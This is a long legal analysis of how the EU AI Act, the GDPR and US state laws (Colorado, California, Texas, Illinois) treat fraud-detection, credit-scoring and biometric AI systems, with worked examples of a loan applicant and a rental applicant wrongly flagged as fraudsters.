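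Some of the criticism goes too far. Maggiore and colleagues warn that police could freely monitor climate protests by citing national security, but a peaceful protest would not meet the EU Court's definition of national security. They also quote Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer and critic of government algorithms, who says that an exception in the Act does not make a practice legal, because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights.

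Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussels told Maggiore and colleagues that oversight usually begins only after a violation, and that the people affected often cannot or will not complain. Her objection is more convincing for emotion recognition and risk scores at the border, which the Act does not require a judge to approve, than for live identification, which normally needs approval in advance.

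### Enforcement so far

The Act's rules on penalties have applied since August 2025, six months after the bans on live identification and crime prediction took effect. Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule* reported that many of the 27 member states had missed the deadline to name a regulator, and that 31 organisations had urged the Commission to keep to the timetable. The organisations singled out Hungary in their letter, and its use of facial recognition was still unchallenged when campaigners reviewed it in 2026.

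The annual reports on live identification should eventually show how often police apply for permission and how often courts refuse, but they will not include searches that police never reported.

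## Fraud detection in European law

Banks, insurers, welfare offices and tax authorities also look for crime, and they scan far more people than police do. The AI Act treats these institutions very differently from one another, even when their software works similarly.

Fraud means deceiving someone to gain money or property. Financial fraud detection systems look for signs of deception, such as a forged payslip, a stolen identity or a card payment that doesn't fit the cardholder's habits. Credit scoring estimates whether a borrower will repay, and an honest person can get a bad score. Money-laundering checks look for people hiding where their money came from, which they can do without cheating the bank. Checks on benefit claims may look for lies, but a claim can also be wrong because the claimant misunderstood a form.

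The Act does not define "financial fraud". A system's class depends mainly on points 5(a) to 5(c) of the high-risk list in Annex III, which cover public benefits, credit, and life and health insurance. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines and the Act's preamble, the main cases come out like this:

| Use | High-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A bank predicts whether a borrower will repay | Yes | Point 5(b) lists it |
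| A bank looks for forged documents in loan applications | No | Point 5(b) has an exception for fraud |
| A bank looks for laundered money | Only if the system also assesses credit | No entry covers it otherwise |
| A welfare office flags claims that may be fraudulent | Yes | Point 5(a) has no exception |
| A life insurer's pricing system also catches applicants who lie | Yes | Point 5(c) has no exception |
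| A private health insurer checks whether claims are genuine | No | Point 5(c) does not cover claims handling |
| A tax office chooses which returns to audit | No | The preamble separates administrative tax work from policing |

### The exception for credit systems

Point 5(b) covers AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or gives them a credit score. The text reprinted by the Future of Life Institute makes an exception for systems "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". The Commission's 2021 proposal exempted only credit tools that small providers built for their own use. The European Parliament's 2023 position replaced that exemption with the one for fraud detection, which the final Act kept.

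Taken literally, the exception matters only where detecting fraud overlaps with judging credit. A program that only spots forged passports doesn't evaluate anyone's creditworthiness, so it wouldn't be on the list anyway.

Fraud detection and credit scoring overlap more than they appear to, because the European Commission defines creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay. Someone who borrows in their own name and never intends to repay is both committing fraud and unwilling to pay. If a model predicts who will miss every instalment, a company could therefore sell it as either a fraud detector or a credit score.

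Under the draft guidelines, fraud detection must be the system's main intended use, "preceding all other purposes". The Commission's example is a system that mainly recognises patterns and anomalies, rather than assessing whether someone can and will repay. The Commission gives as a typical case a tool that finds forged or altered identity documents, income statements and bank statements. A system that passes this test is not classed as high-risk, even if a bank uses its output in a credit assessment.

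The word "main" does not appear in point 5(b), and using it conflicts with what the Commission writes a few pages later about software that calculates how much capital a bank must hold. Under that later passage, a system is high-risk if credit scoring is any one of its purposes, whether or not it is the main one. A product that spends 70% of its time spotting fraud and 30% scoring credit would therefore be exempt under the first passage and high-risk under the later one.

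The two passages are consistent only if the exception covers a fraud system whose results someone else uses in a credit assessment, but not one that produces a credit score itself. This is also the more sensible reading, because a credit score can prevent someone from getting a mortgage even if it is only a secondary output of a fraud tool.

The AI Act's *Recital 58* suggests a narrower exception than point 5(b), covering systems "provided for by Union law for the purpose of detecting fraud" in financial services. Banks' transaction monitoring systems would qualify because EU payment rules require them, but a lender's own tool for finding suspicious loan applications might not. However, point 5(b) does not require that Union law provide for the system, and a recital cannot add that condition.

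The Commission does not apply the condition either. It cites the recital to support the view that fraud detection should not be high-risk "in general", but the recital does not go that far. The Commission is much stricter about capital calculations, which the same sentence of the recital also exempts, because it relies on the wording of Annex III, which mentions only fraud.

All of this could still change. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and had not published a final version by early December. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, by the privacy software company Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission took comments until 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission acknowledges in the general part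 of the draft, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026).

### Money laundering and insurance

The exception does not cover systems that detect money laundering or terrorist financing. The European Commission reasons that these activities have their own EU legislation and are not related to financial fraud. This usually makes no difference, because a system that only detects money laundering is not on the high-risk list. It becomes high-risk if the bank also intends it to assess credit and the two functions are linked.

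A separate EU regulation on money laundering will fill part of the gap from 10 July 2027. It lets banks use AI for anti-money-laundering checks, but a person must take a meaningful part in any decision to refuse or drop a customer. The customer can ask for an explanation and challenge the decision, except where it concerns a report of a suspicious transaction.

Point 5(c), on life and health insurance, has no fraud exception. If an insurer's pricing model also detects applicants who lie about smoking, the whole model is high-risk. William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* identifies the only way to avoid this, which is to make the fraud tool a separate system with a distinct purpose.

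The missing exception has limited effect because point 5(c) covers only risk assessment and pricing. Under the draft guidelines, a system that checks whether a health insurance claim is valid falls outside that point, even though a mistake could leave a patient with a hospital bill. Car and home insurance aren't on the list either. Insurers therefore face the high-risk duties when they decide whom to cover and at what price, but usually not when they look for false claims, which account for much insurance fraud.

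Point 5(a) covers public healthcare services. A public health fund that used AI to decide whether to pay for a patient's treatment could therefore have a high-risk system, even if a private insurer using the same software did not.

### Why a flagged benefit claim is different

Point 5(a) covers AI that public authorities, or firms acting for them, use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission gives the example of a system that looks for irregularities or signs of fraud in applications for sickness benefit. A case handler then decides whether a flagged claim is fraudulent. The system is still high-risk, because the flag can lead to further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal.

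All of these things can also happen to someone who applies for a loan. Without the exception in point 5(b), the reasoning that makes the welfare system high-risk would apply equally to a bank's fraud model.

There are two reasons to treat benefits more strictly than lending. People who claim benefits often depend on the money, and they can't take their claim to a competing welfare office the way a borrower can try another bank. The second reason is weaker if banks share their fraud warnings, because one mistaken flag could then hurt the borrower's applications to other lenders.

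The distinction is hardest to defend when the same authority provides both benefits and loans. The Commission treats publicly subsidised loans, such as those for home renovations, as financial services under point 5(b), while housing benefit falls under point 5(a). If a family applied to one office for both, only the fraud check on the benefit claim would be high-risk, even though the family might well need the loan more.

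### Tax offices and the ban on predicting crime

Recital 59 of the AI Act says that AI "specifically intended to be used for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities" should not be classified as high-risk law enforcement AI. The same applies to AI used for administrative analysis by financial intelligence units, the national offices that receive banks' reports of suspected money laundering.

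A tax office can therefore use a model to choose which returns to audit without meeting the high-risk duties. If investigators use AI to profile a suspect while preparing a prosecution for tax evasion, that system falls under the policing entries. The recital doesn't settle whether an audit model remains exempt when it flags someone and the tax office passes the file to prosecutors. It probably does, because its intended purpose was administrative, even though its output started a criminal case.

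The recital also doesn't exempt everything a tax office does. The Dutch tax administration paid out childcare benefits for many years, and a model used to detect fraud in those claims would fall under point 5(a). But the draft guidelines exclude tax relief from that point, even if it provides the same financial support. A parent's protection under the high-risk rules could therefore depend on whether the government helps with childcare costs through a payment or a tax cut.

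The ban on predicting crime solely from profiling or personality traits is not limited to police. Under *Recital 42*, nobody should be judged on behaviour predicted solely from characteristics such as nationality, number of children, level of debt or type of car. The recital adds that the ban does not affect analysis that avoids profiling individuals, such as estimating "the likelihood of financial fraud by undertakings on the basis of suspicious transactions".

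"Undertakings" are businesses, so the example most naturally refers to fraud that businesses commit. On that reading, it gives no clear permission to profile private customers. A bank that blocks a card because someone used it in Lisbon and Helsinki within an hour is responding to a transaction, whereas a bank that rejects applicants as likely fraudsters because of their birthplace and debts is judging the person.

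In Principle's *Monitoring fraud under the Artificial Intelligence Act* argues that the presumption of innocence behind the ban extends well beyond the courtroom to social and economic life. On this view, the bank that judges people by their birthplace does what the ban is meant to prevent. The Commission's 2025 guidelines are more lenient. Under them, the ban generally does not cover companies that profile customers in the ordinary course of business to protect their own interests, but it can cover companies that act for the police or are legally required to screen people for particular offences. A bank's ordinary fraud model is therefore probably outside the ban, though discrimination law and the GDPR may still forbid it.

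### One loan application, two models

Suppose Marta, a self-employed translator, applies online for a €12,000 loan to repair her roof. The bank uses two models. The fraud model examines her documents and gives her a fraud score between 0 and 1. The credit model uses her income and payment history to estimate the chance that she will default.

Marta has merged two bank statements into one file. The fraud model treats the altered file as a sign of forgery and gives her a score of 0.91, although every figure in it is correct. The credit model would have put her chance of default at 3%, well within the bank's limit.

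What the Act requires depends on how the bank connects the two models:

| What the bank does with the flag | Fraud model | Credit model | Protection against the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects anyone above 0.8 before checking credit | Not high-risk | Never runs | None from the high-risk rules |
| Feeds the fraud score into the credit model | Not high-risk | High-risk | Tests, logs and oversight of the credit model |
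| Uses one model to produce both scores | Part of the same system | Probably high-risk | The full set of duties |

In the first case, none of the strict rules apply to the mistaken flag. Nobody had to test whether the fraud model makes more mistakes about self-employed people, whose paperwork is often untidy. The bank doesn't have to keep the model's logs for six months or give anyone the power to overrule it. Marta has no right under the Act to an explanation of the model's role in her rejection.

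The Act protects her better in the second case, where the fraud model only contributes to the decision, than in the first, where it decides everything. The credit model's provider must test its accuracy, and a good test would show what happens when one of its inputs is wrong. The person overseeing the credit model might also notice that the fraud score alone made the model rate a safe borrower as a bad one. The Commission's rule against splitting a system into parts might catch some banks that do so on purpose, but the draft also expressly allows a fraud system's output to feed a credit assessment.

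A bank must also assess the credit model's effects on fundamental rights before deploying it. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is consulting until 15 January 2027 on a template for this assessment, which will be compulsory from 2 December 2027. The bank could complete the whole template for the credit model without examining the fraud model that turned Marta away.

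Even a fairly accurate model can reject more honest people than fraudsters. If 50 of 10,000 loan applications are fraudulent, a model that catches 40 of them and wrongly flags 1% of honest applicants will produce about 140 flags, about 100 of them false. The bank may still find this worthwhile, because one fraudulent loan can cost it more than the profit on several good ones, but its accounts don't include the harm to the honest applicants.

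### What the GDPR still requires

Data protection law applies to both of the bank's models. The GDPR makes fraud detection easier to justify but does not exempt it.

An organisation needs a legal basis to process personal data, and a company can often rely on its "legitimate interests". Recital 47 of the GDPR recognises processing "strictly necessary for the purposes of preventing fraud" as such an interest, which meets the first part of a three-part test. The company must also show that it needs the data for this purpose and that the person's interests and rights do not outweigh its own. A bank that checks a customer's bank statement for signs of fraud would easily pass, but one that searches the customer's social media for photographs of expensive holidays probably would not.

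Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks, so a welfare office needs a basis in law for its fraud checks. Stricter rules may also apply if a bank shares a list of suspected fraudsters with other lenders, because the GDPR restricts the use of data about criminal offences.

Marta can ask to see her data and have errors corrected. She can also object to the processing, and the bank must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. These rights are useful only if she knows about the flag, and a bank can reject an application without mentioning fraud.

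Article 22 offers stronger protection by giving people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An automatic rejection at a fraud score of 0.8 would therefore normally count as such a decision.

There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate the decision if

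- this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards; or
- the person explicitly consents.

Recital 71 of the GDPR mentions "fraud and tax-evasion monitoring" as something that legislation can authorise, but the recital itself authorises nothing. To use this ground, a bank needs a specific law that applies to it, and that law must protect the people it affects. If the bank relies on the contract or on consent instead, Marta can give her side, contest the result and have a person review her case. The reviewer would see in a minute or two that the figures matched.

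In November 2025 the Commission proposed widening the contract exception so that it could apply even when a person could have made the decision. Under that wording, banks could more easily reject applications automatically, but they would still have to offer human review afterwards.

Consumer law also gives borrowers some protection. National laws based on the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, which were due to apply from 20 November 2026, give them a right to an explanation and a human review when a lender assesses their creditworthiness automatically. But a bank could argue that a fraud check is not a creditworthiness assessment, so the distinction between the two models could again leave Marta without protection.

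### The SCHUFA ruling

A bank might try to avoid Article 22 by buying its scores from another company. The seller could say that it makes no decisions, and the bank could say that its own employee made the decision. The EU Court of Justice addressed this arrangement on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency.

A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

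The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The judges were concerned that people would otherwise lose their protection, because the lender often could not explain the score and the agency would not have to. They also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, so people do not have to object first.

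The ruling concerned predictions about whether people would pay. The Court has not yet applied it to fraud scores, but its reasoning fits them very well. If a company sells fraud scores to a bank that rejects almost everyone above a threshold, the seller is probably making the decisions.

A provider that intends its product for fraud detection can stay outside the AI Act's high-risk class even when a credit decision depends on the result, but that dependence can bring the provider within Article 22 of the GDPR. A bank that treats the AI Act's exception as permission to automate its rejections could therefore break the law.

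Banks can avoid Article 22 by having people make real decisions. Having an employee approve 400 rejections a day without opening the files would not be enough. How often staff overturn the model's flags is useful evidence of real review, although a low figure might only mean that the model is accurate. A better check would be to give a second group of staff some of the same files without the fraud scores and compare the two groups' decisions.

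A 2025 ruling makes it harder for companies to keep their methods secret. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. If a company claims that the details are trade secrets, it must give them to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The same approach could work for fraud models, since a judge could examine the thresholds without revealing them to every applicant.

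These rights mostly help people after they have suffered a wrong decision. The GDPR does require an assessment of high-risk processing in advance, and Recital 71 calls for sound statistical methods that minimise errors. But neither puts a fraud model's developer under the AI Act's detailed duties to test, document and log the system before selling it.

### Should the exception be wider?

Banks and insurers can make a reasonable case for a wider exception. Fraud has victims besides the bank, including the person in whose name a thief takes out a loan. Fraudsters change their methods quickly, and a provider might respond too slowly if it had to repeat a conformity assessment for every significant change to its model. The "main intended use" test also creates uncertainty for companies that sell fraud and credit tools on one platform. It also seems odd that a bank can use a fraud exception when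 assessing a borrower, but a life insurer cannot when assessing an applicant.

The Act's own rules weaken the speed argument. Providers can plan changes in advance and include them in the original assessment, so routine retraining need not trigger another one. Providers of credit and insurance systems also carry out the assessment themselves, so they don't have to wait for an outside body. Life insurers can already keep a separate fraud tool outside the high-risk class. They would gain from an exception mainly if they wanted one system to both detect lies and set prices, and mistakes would be hardest to trace in such a system.

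A wider exception would also give companies a reason to call a credit model a fraud model. The two kinds of model use much of the same data, and only the provider knows exactly why it built the product.

Testing is also more important for fraud models because their false alarms are hard to detect. A bank learns that its credit model was wrong when a borrower rated as safe defaults, but it usually doesn't find out when it has rejected an honest person as a fraudster. It may even record the rejection as detected fraud and train the next version of the model on it.

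The complaint about uncertainty over combined systems is fair, but the Commission could resolve it by clarifying that any system that produces a credit score is high-risk. Lawmakers could then replace the exception with a narrower one that lets banks keep their detection rules secret and delay telling a suspect, but still requires tests and logs. The EU's new money-laundering regulation already takes a similar approach, protecting reports of suspicious transactions while requiring a person to be involved before a bank turns a customer away.

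## Anti-fraud and cybersecurity exemptions in United States law

The European exception for financial fraud depends on what a provider mainly intends its system to do, while American exemptions more often depend on what a tool contributes to a decision or who uses it. Congress has passed no general AI law, so most of these exemptions come from the states. Colorado enacted the best-known ones and rewrote them before the first version took effect.

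### Colorado's "unless" clause

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205*, which became law in May 2024, required companies to take reasonable care that "high-risk" AI systems did not discriminate. A system was high-risk if it made, or was a "substantial factor" in making, a consequential decision, meaning one about education, jobs, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

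The law then exempted certain technologies from the high-risk category unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in making one. The exempted technologies included cybersecurity tools, firewalls and "anti-fraud technology that does not use facial recognition technology".

That condition leaves the list with no effect. The law exempts a listed technology only when it is not a substantial factor in a consequential decision, and such a system was never high-risk. A firewall that plays no part in these decisions therefore needs no exemption, and an anti-fraud tool that plays a substantial part is high-risk whether or not it is on the list.

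The wording about facial recognition had no effect here either, for the same reason. The list may have reassured companies that make spreadsheets and spell-checkers, but it did not exempt any fraud detector that the main definition covered.

A separate, potentially broader clause provided that nothing in the law restricted anyone's ability to prevent, detect or respond to fraud, identity theft, security incidents and other illegal activity "by any means other than the use of facial recognition technology". A company that relied on this clause had to prove that it qualified.

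### A tenant refused on a fraud score

Suppose Renee, who drives for two delivery firms, applies to rent an apartment in Denver. The landlord's software checks her payslips and produces a fraud score from 0 to 100. One of the firms changed its payroll company in March, so her payslips come in two layouts. The software gives her 84, and the landlord rejects anyone who scores above 75.

Under the 2024 law this system would have been high-risk, because housing is on the list of consequential decisions and the landlord based one on an AI prediction. It would still have been high-risk if an employee had looked at the score before refusing her, because the score only had to assist the decision and be capable of changing its outcome to count as a substantial factor.

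The landlord would therefore have had to tell Renee about the system before deciding. After the refusal, it would have had to tell her the main reasons, how the system contributed to them, and the type and source of the data. She could have corrected errors and appealed, with human review if technically feasible. Under some conditions, a landlord with fewer than 50 employees would have been exempt from the annual impact assessment and the risk management programme, but not from these duties to Renee.

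The landlord's best defence would have been the separate fraud clause, on the grounds that turning away people with forged payslips is fraud prevention and that it did not use facial recognition. But allowing an appeal doesn't stop anyone from detecting forgeries. The clause protected the ability to fight fraud, which the landlord would still have had after phoning Renee's employer. It also seems unlikely that lawmakers kept decisive anti-fraud tools in the high-risk class in one section and exempted them all in another. The clause would more plausibly have let the landlord keep its detection rules secret.

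No court ever considered the question. Colorado lawmakers postponed the 2024 law's effective date from February to June 2026. According to Lowenstein's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, a federal lawsuit then challenged the law, and the attorney general confirmed that he would not enforce it while its replacement was pending.

### What the 2026 law exempts

The governor signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026). It applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It covers automated technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

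Rice, in *SB 189*, a comparison for the Future of Privacy Forum, points out that the new law drops the duty of care, risk management policies, impact assessments and incident reports. The remaining requirements are mostly notice, record-keeping, data correction and human review. An exemption from the 2026 law therefore removes much less than one from the 2024 law would have.

Rice also counts fewer exemptions in the new law overall, but the fraud exemption is broader. The definition of "consequential decision" no longer includes "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention", and this exclusion has no "unless" clause. Cybersecurity and money-laundering controls have similar exclusions.

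Renee's landlord would read the fraud exclusion literally and argue that scoring her payslips is an activity relating to fraud prevention technology, so there was no consequential decision and she has no rights under the law. The neighbouring exclusions support this reading, because those for routine business processes, summarising tools and academic administration apply only if the activity does not materially influence a decision. This suggests that lawmakers deliberately left that limit out of the fraud exclusion.

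Some lawyers read the exclusion more narrowly. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (2026) treats fraud tools as exempt only to the extent that they perform compliance functions, "rather than making the kind of consequential decisions covered by the law". On this reading, a tool would be exempt when it checks a rental applicant's payslips but not when it refuses the applicant an apartment.

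The narrow reading has some support in another clause, under which the law does not require disclosures that would compromise fraud prevention programmes "required by law". If the law already excluded every use of a fraud tool, this clause would add little. It would still matter in some cases, because an explanation of an ordinary credit decision might also reveal how a bank detects fraud.

The literal reading fits the words better, and the narrow one fits the purpose of the law better. Until a court or the attorney general settles the matter, Renee's position is this:

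| | 2024 law | 2026 law, narrow reading | 2026 law, literal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before the decision | Yes | Yes, possibly through a public notice | No |
| Explanation of the refusal | Yes, with the main reasons | Yes, within 30 days, with the tool's role | No |
| Correction of her data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable | No |
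| Annual impact assessment | Yes, except for some small landlords | No | No |

If the literal reading is right, the exclusion is a loophole, because the need for secrecy does not explain why nobody should have to look at Renee's payslips again.

The new law also drops the 2024 law's requirement that the landlord show its conduct qualified for the fraud clause. Because the exclusion is now part of a definition, the attorney general, who alone can enforce these duties, would probably have to show that the decision was consequential. Lawmakers gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need less than half of one extra employee.

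### What happened to the facial recognition condition

Colorado's lawmakers passed the state's AI law in May 2024, five months after the Federal Trade Commission accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves. The case gave them a recent example of the technology's risks.

The AI Policy Working Group, which the governor had convened, kept the condition in its March 2026 draft, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026). The draft combined cybersecurity, fraud prevention, anti-money-laundering efforts and sanctions compliance in a single exclusion. The exclusion did not cover facial recognition unless its sole purpose was to confirm that people were who they claimed to be.

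Lawmakers then split this exclusion into three clauses, with the limit on facial recognition only in the clause on economic sanctions. This arrangement was already in the version of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) that the Senate amended on 6 May, and it remained in the final law.

Suppose Renee's landlord compares her selfie with a file of people whom other landlords have accused of fraud. The March draft would not have exempted that search, because the search does more than confirm her identity. The final fraud clause is not limited to confirming identity, so read literally, it exempts the search.

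This may have been an accident. The sanctions clause also mentions the federal Red Flags Rule, which requires banks and other creditors to guard against identity theft and has little to do with sanctions. The drafters appear to have split a long sentence without checking which words belonged to which part. A lender that uses facial recognition in its identity theft programme could therefore fall under both the sanctions clause, which limits the technology, and the fraud clause, which doesn't. Colorado's privacy law has separate rules on biometric data, so a facial recognition search might be unlawful even without the AI law.

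The change also affects cybersecurity. An employer might use a security product that scores job applicants on how likely they are to leak company data. Under the 2024 law, that score would have been a substantial factor in a hiring decision, but the employer can now argue that the whole activity relates to cybersecurity. Antivirus programs and firewalls have a firmer exemption because the new law does not count them as automated decision-making technology, though they rarely cause anyone to lose a job or a home.

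### California, Texas and Illinois

California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The state's privacy regulator had proposed letting people opt out of such decisions, except where a business needed the technology for security, fraud prevention or safety and used it solely for that purpose. The final regulations, which the state approved in September 2025, do not include this exception.

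In California, a business can still withhold information that would weaken its defences against fraud or security incidents. It also doesn't have to offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. These rules fit the case for secrecy much better than Colorado's blanket exclusion does, because they let a business hide how its fraud detector works but not make the detector's decisions final.

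California's rules cover fewer decisions, though. They cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so they do not apply to a landlord whose staff understand the fraud score, look at the other evidence and can overrule the score. They also apply only to businesses that the state's privacy law covers, which excludes most small landlords. The privacy law also exempts much of the data that federal financial privacy and credit reporting laws regulate. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) notes that Colorado's law applies to various data sets that California leaves out.

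Texas's 2025 AI law, in force since 1 January 2026, instead mainly bans AI built or used with harmful intent, such as an intent to discriminate unlawfully. It does not require a private landlord to explain an automated refusal, so a fraud exemption would remove few obligations.

The important exemption in Texas is in the state's older biometric law, which its AI law amended. The biometric law generally requires companies to inform people and get their consent before capturing their face geometry for a commercial purpose. It no longer applies to AI that a company develops or deploys to prevent or investigate fraud, identity theft, security incidents or other illegal activity. This exemption covers facial recognition, which Colorado's 2024 law excluded from its fraud exemption.

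The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 has no fraud exemption of this kind. A company must give notice and get a written release before it collects someone's face geometry, even to catch thieves. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. But the act does not apply "in any manner" to financial institutions subject to the privacy rules of the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999.

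### Exempting a whole organisation

Illinois's biometric law exempts organisations by type, regardless of what they use their software for. It does not apply to a bank's face scans, whether the bank uses them to stop fraud, record its employees' working hours or study its customers' moods.

The exemption can also cover universities, because lending money to students can make them financial institutions under the federal law. In 2022 federal judges dismissed claims against Northwestern, DePaul and Bradley universities over software that scanned students' faces during online exams. The exemption presumably exists because federal law already protects customers' financial data. Exam monitoring has nothing to do with that data, so exempting it is a clear loophole.

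Exemptions by organisation are easy to check and can avoid duplicate rules, but one supervised activity can free all the others.

Colorado's 2024 AI law treated a bank as compliant only if supervisors examined it under published rules on high-risk AI that were at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. Those rules also had to require regular audits for compliance with discrimination law and action against any discrimination the AI caused. Ordinary guidance on bank models would probably not have met that test. Texas requires less. It treats a federally insured bank as complying with its ban on AI discrimination if the bank obeys federal and state banking law.

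The 2026 Colorado law has no exemption specifically for banks. It keeps an exemption for insurers subject to the state's rules on algorithms, but only "in the practice of insurance", so an insurer that uses AI to choose its employees must comply with the law. Most health-care organisations also have an exemption that does not extend to hiring. Illinois could have avoided the result in the university cases with a similar limit.

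| Law | Exemption for fraud or security uses | Exemption for organisations | Facial recognition to stop fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado 2024 (never applied) | List with no effect; separate clause | Banks under equivalent rules; insurers; some others | Outside the fraud clause |
| Colorado 2026 | Broad, without an "unless" clause | Insurers and health-care bodies, with limits | Exempt on a literal reading |
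| California | Secrecy only | Businesses outside the state privacy law | Treated like other automated decisions |
| Texas | In the biometric law | Insured banks and insurers, for the discrimination ban | Exempt from the biometric law |
| Illinois biometric law | None | Financial institutions | Needs consent, except at financial institutions |

### What federal law still requires of fraud models

A bank exempt from a state's AI law must still answer to its supervisors. In April 2026 the federal banking agencies replaced guidance from 2011 on model risk, which is the danger that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. The new guidance covers fraud models as well as credit models.

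Under this approach, people who did not build a model should challenge its design, check its data and compare its predictions with later outcomes. A bank should examine its most important models most closely, so a fraud model that screens every new account would deserve more attention than one that sorts a few hundred expense claims.

This substitute for state law has gaps. The guidance is not binding, and the agencies aimed it mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it would not cover a language model that checks payslips for forgery, although supervisors can still object to unsafe practices. It also puts protecting the bank ahead of protecting honest customers whom the bank's model rejects.

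Two older federal laws give customers their own rights. Under one, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must normally notify an applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application, and must give specific reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not specific enough. The Act has no general exception for fraud models, but a lender whose model flags a payslip as a possible forgery can write "unable to verify income", which may be accurate without revealing that a model flagged a possible crime.

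The Fair Credit Reporting Act might help Renee, though the Equal Credit Opportunity Act normally does not, because a lease is not usually credit. A screening company that evaluates information about tenants and sells reports for use in rental decisions is generally a consumer reporting agency. A landlord who refuses someone because of its report must name the company. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors, which the company must usually investigate within 30 days. The company must also follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible, and Renee can sue it if it doesn't.

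These rights depend on how the landlord obtained the score. A landlord that builds its own model and runs it only on documents from the applicant has no outside report to disclose. Some vendors sell identity and fraud checks on the condition that customers do not use them to decide who gets credit or housing, and say the product is therefore not a consumer report. A landlord that ignores this condition can leave the applicant without the notice she needs to discover the mistake. Even a successful dispute corrects only the report, and someone else will probably be living in the apartment by the time the screening company has investigated.

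### What businesses and consumer groups want

Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules under the new law by 1 January 2027, and both sides have tried to change his drafts. Crenshaw (2026) wrote *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. He objects to a draft rule that would give people their actual scores when they ask for their data, and argues that fraudsters could use the scores to work out a model's logic.

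This is a real risk, because a fraudster learns from a refusal only that the application failed, but if his score falls from 84 to 62 after he changes a font, he learns what to fix. Testing changes this way would be slow under the draft rules, though. AFSA's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026), a letter from a trade association of consumer lenders, notes that the rules follow California's timetable for responding to requests, which allows 45 days. The attorney general could also let companies disclose a broad range instead of the exact score. Crenshaw would prefer companies to reveal only the categories of data behind a score. Renee would then learn that the software had used her payslips, but not that it had flagged them as forged.

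In his objection, he also assumes that the law covers some fraud scores. If the literal reading of the exclusion were clearly right, businesses would have much less reason to worry about disclosing those scores.

Crenshaw's other main complaint is about human review. The draft presumes that a tool influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output and the outcome agreed with it. He argues that an employee may reach the same conclusion independently, and that the presumption "penalizes accuracy". That is a fair point about a reviewer who has studied the file, but the draft already lets companies rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review. Without the presumption, Renee would have to show what an employee she has never met was thinking.

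He also wants the rules to exclude tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as cut-offs. That makes sense for a minimum income, but it would be a mistake for a cut-off on a model's score, because the landlord chose the cut-off of 75 but the software produced the score that put Renee above it.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay filed joint comments on the draft rules in October 2026. They welcomed the rules as a step forward but warned that companies could use several provisions to evade responsibility. The fraud exclusion gives good grounds for this concern, because a landlord can describe almost any check on an applicant's honesty as fraud prevention.

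The attorney general can't rewrite the exclusion, but he can clarify the law. He could state that checking documents for fraud is exempt but refusing someone a home because of the result is not. Companies would keep their detection rules secret, and a person would look at Renee's payslips. Even then, enforcement may start slowly. Crenshaw says the department plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, and a landlord who relied on the statute's literal wording would have a good argument that the violation was neither.

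## Research, testing and models used inside the company

The exemptions for fraud and security tools cover systems that organisations already use on customers. Two exclusions in the AI Act apply earlier, while people are still studying or building a system. Article 2(6) excludes purely scientific systems and models, and Article 2(8) excludes work before release or first use.

Recital 25, which AI Act Explorer reprints, bases both exclusions on support for innovation and freedom of science. Both apply whether a university or a company does the work, but they exclude different things.

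| | Article 2(6) | Article 2(8) |
|---|---|---|
| What it excludes | A system or model built only for science | Work on any system or model before release or first use |
| Can a company rely on it? | Yes, if science is the sole purpose | Yes, even for product development |
| When does it end? | When the system gets another purpose | When someone places the result on the market or puts it into service |
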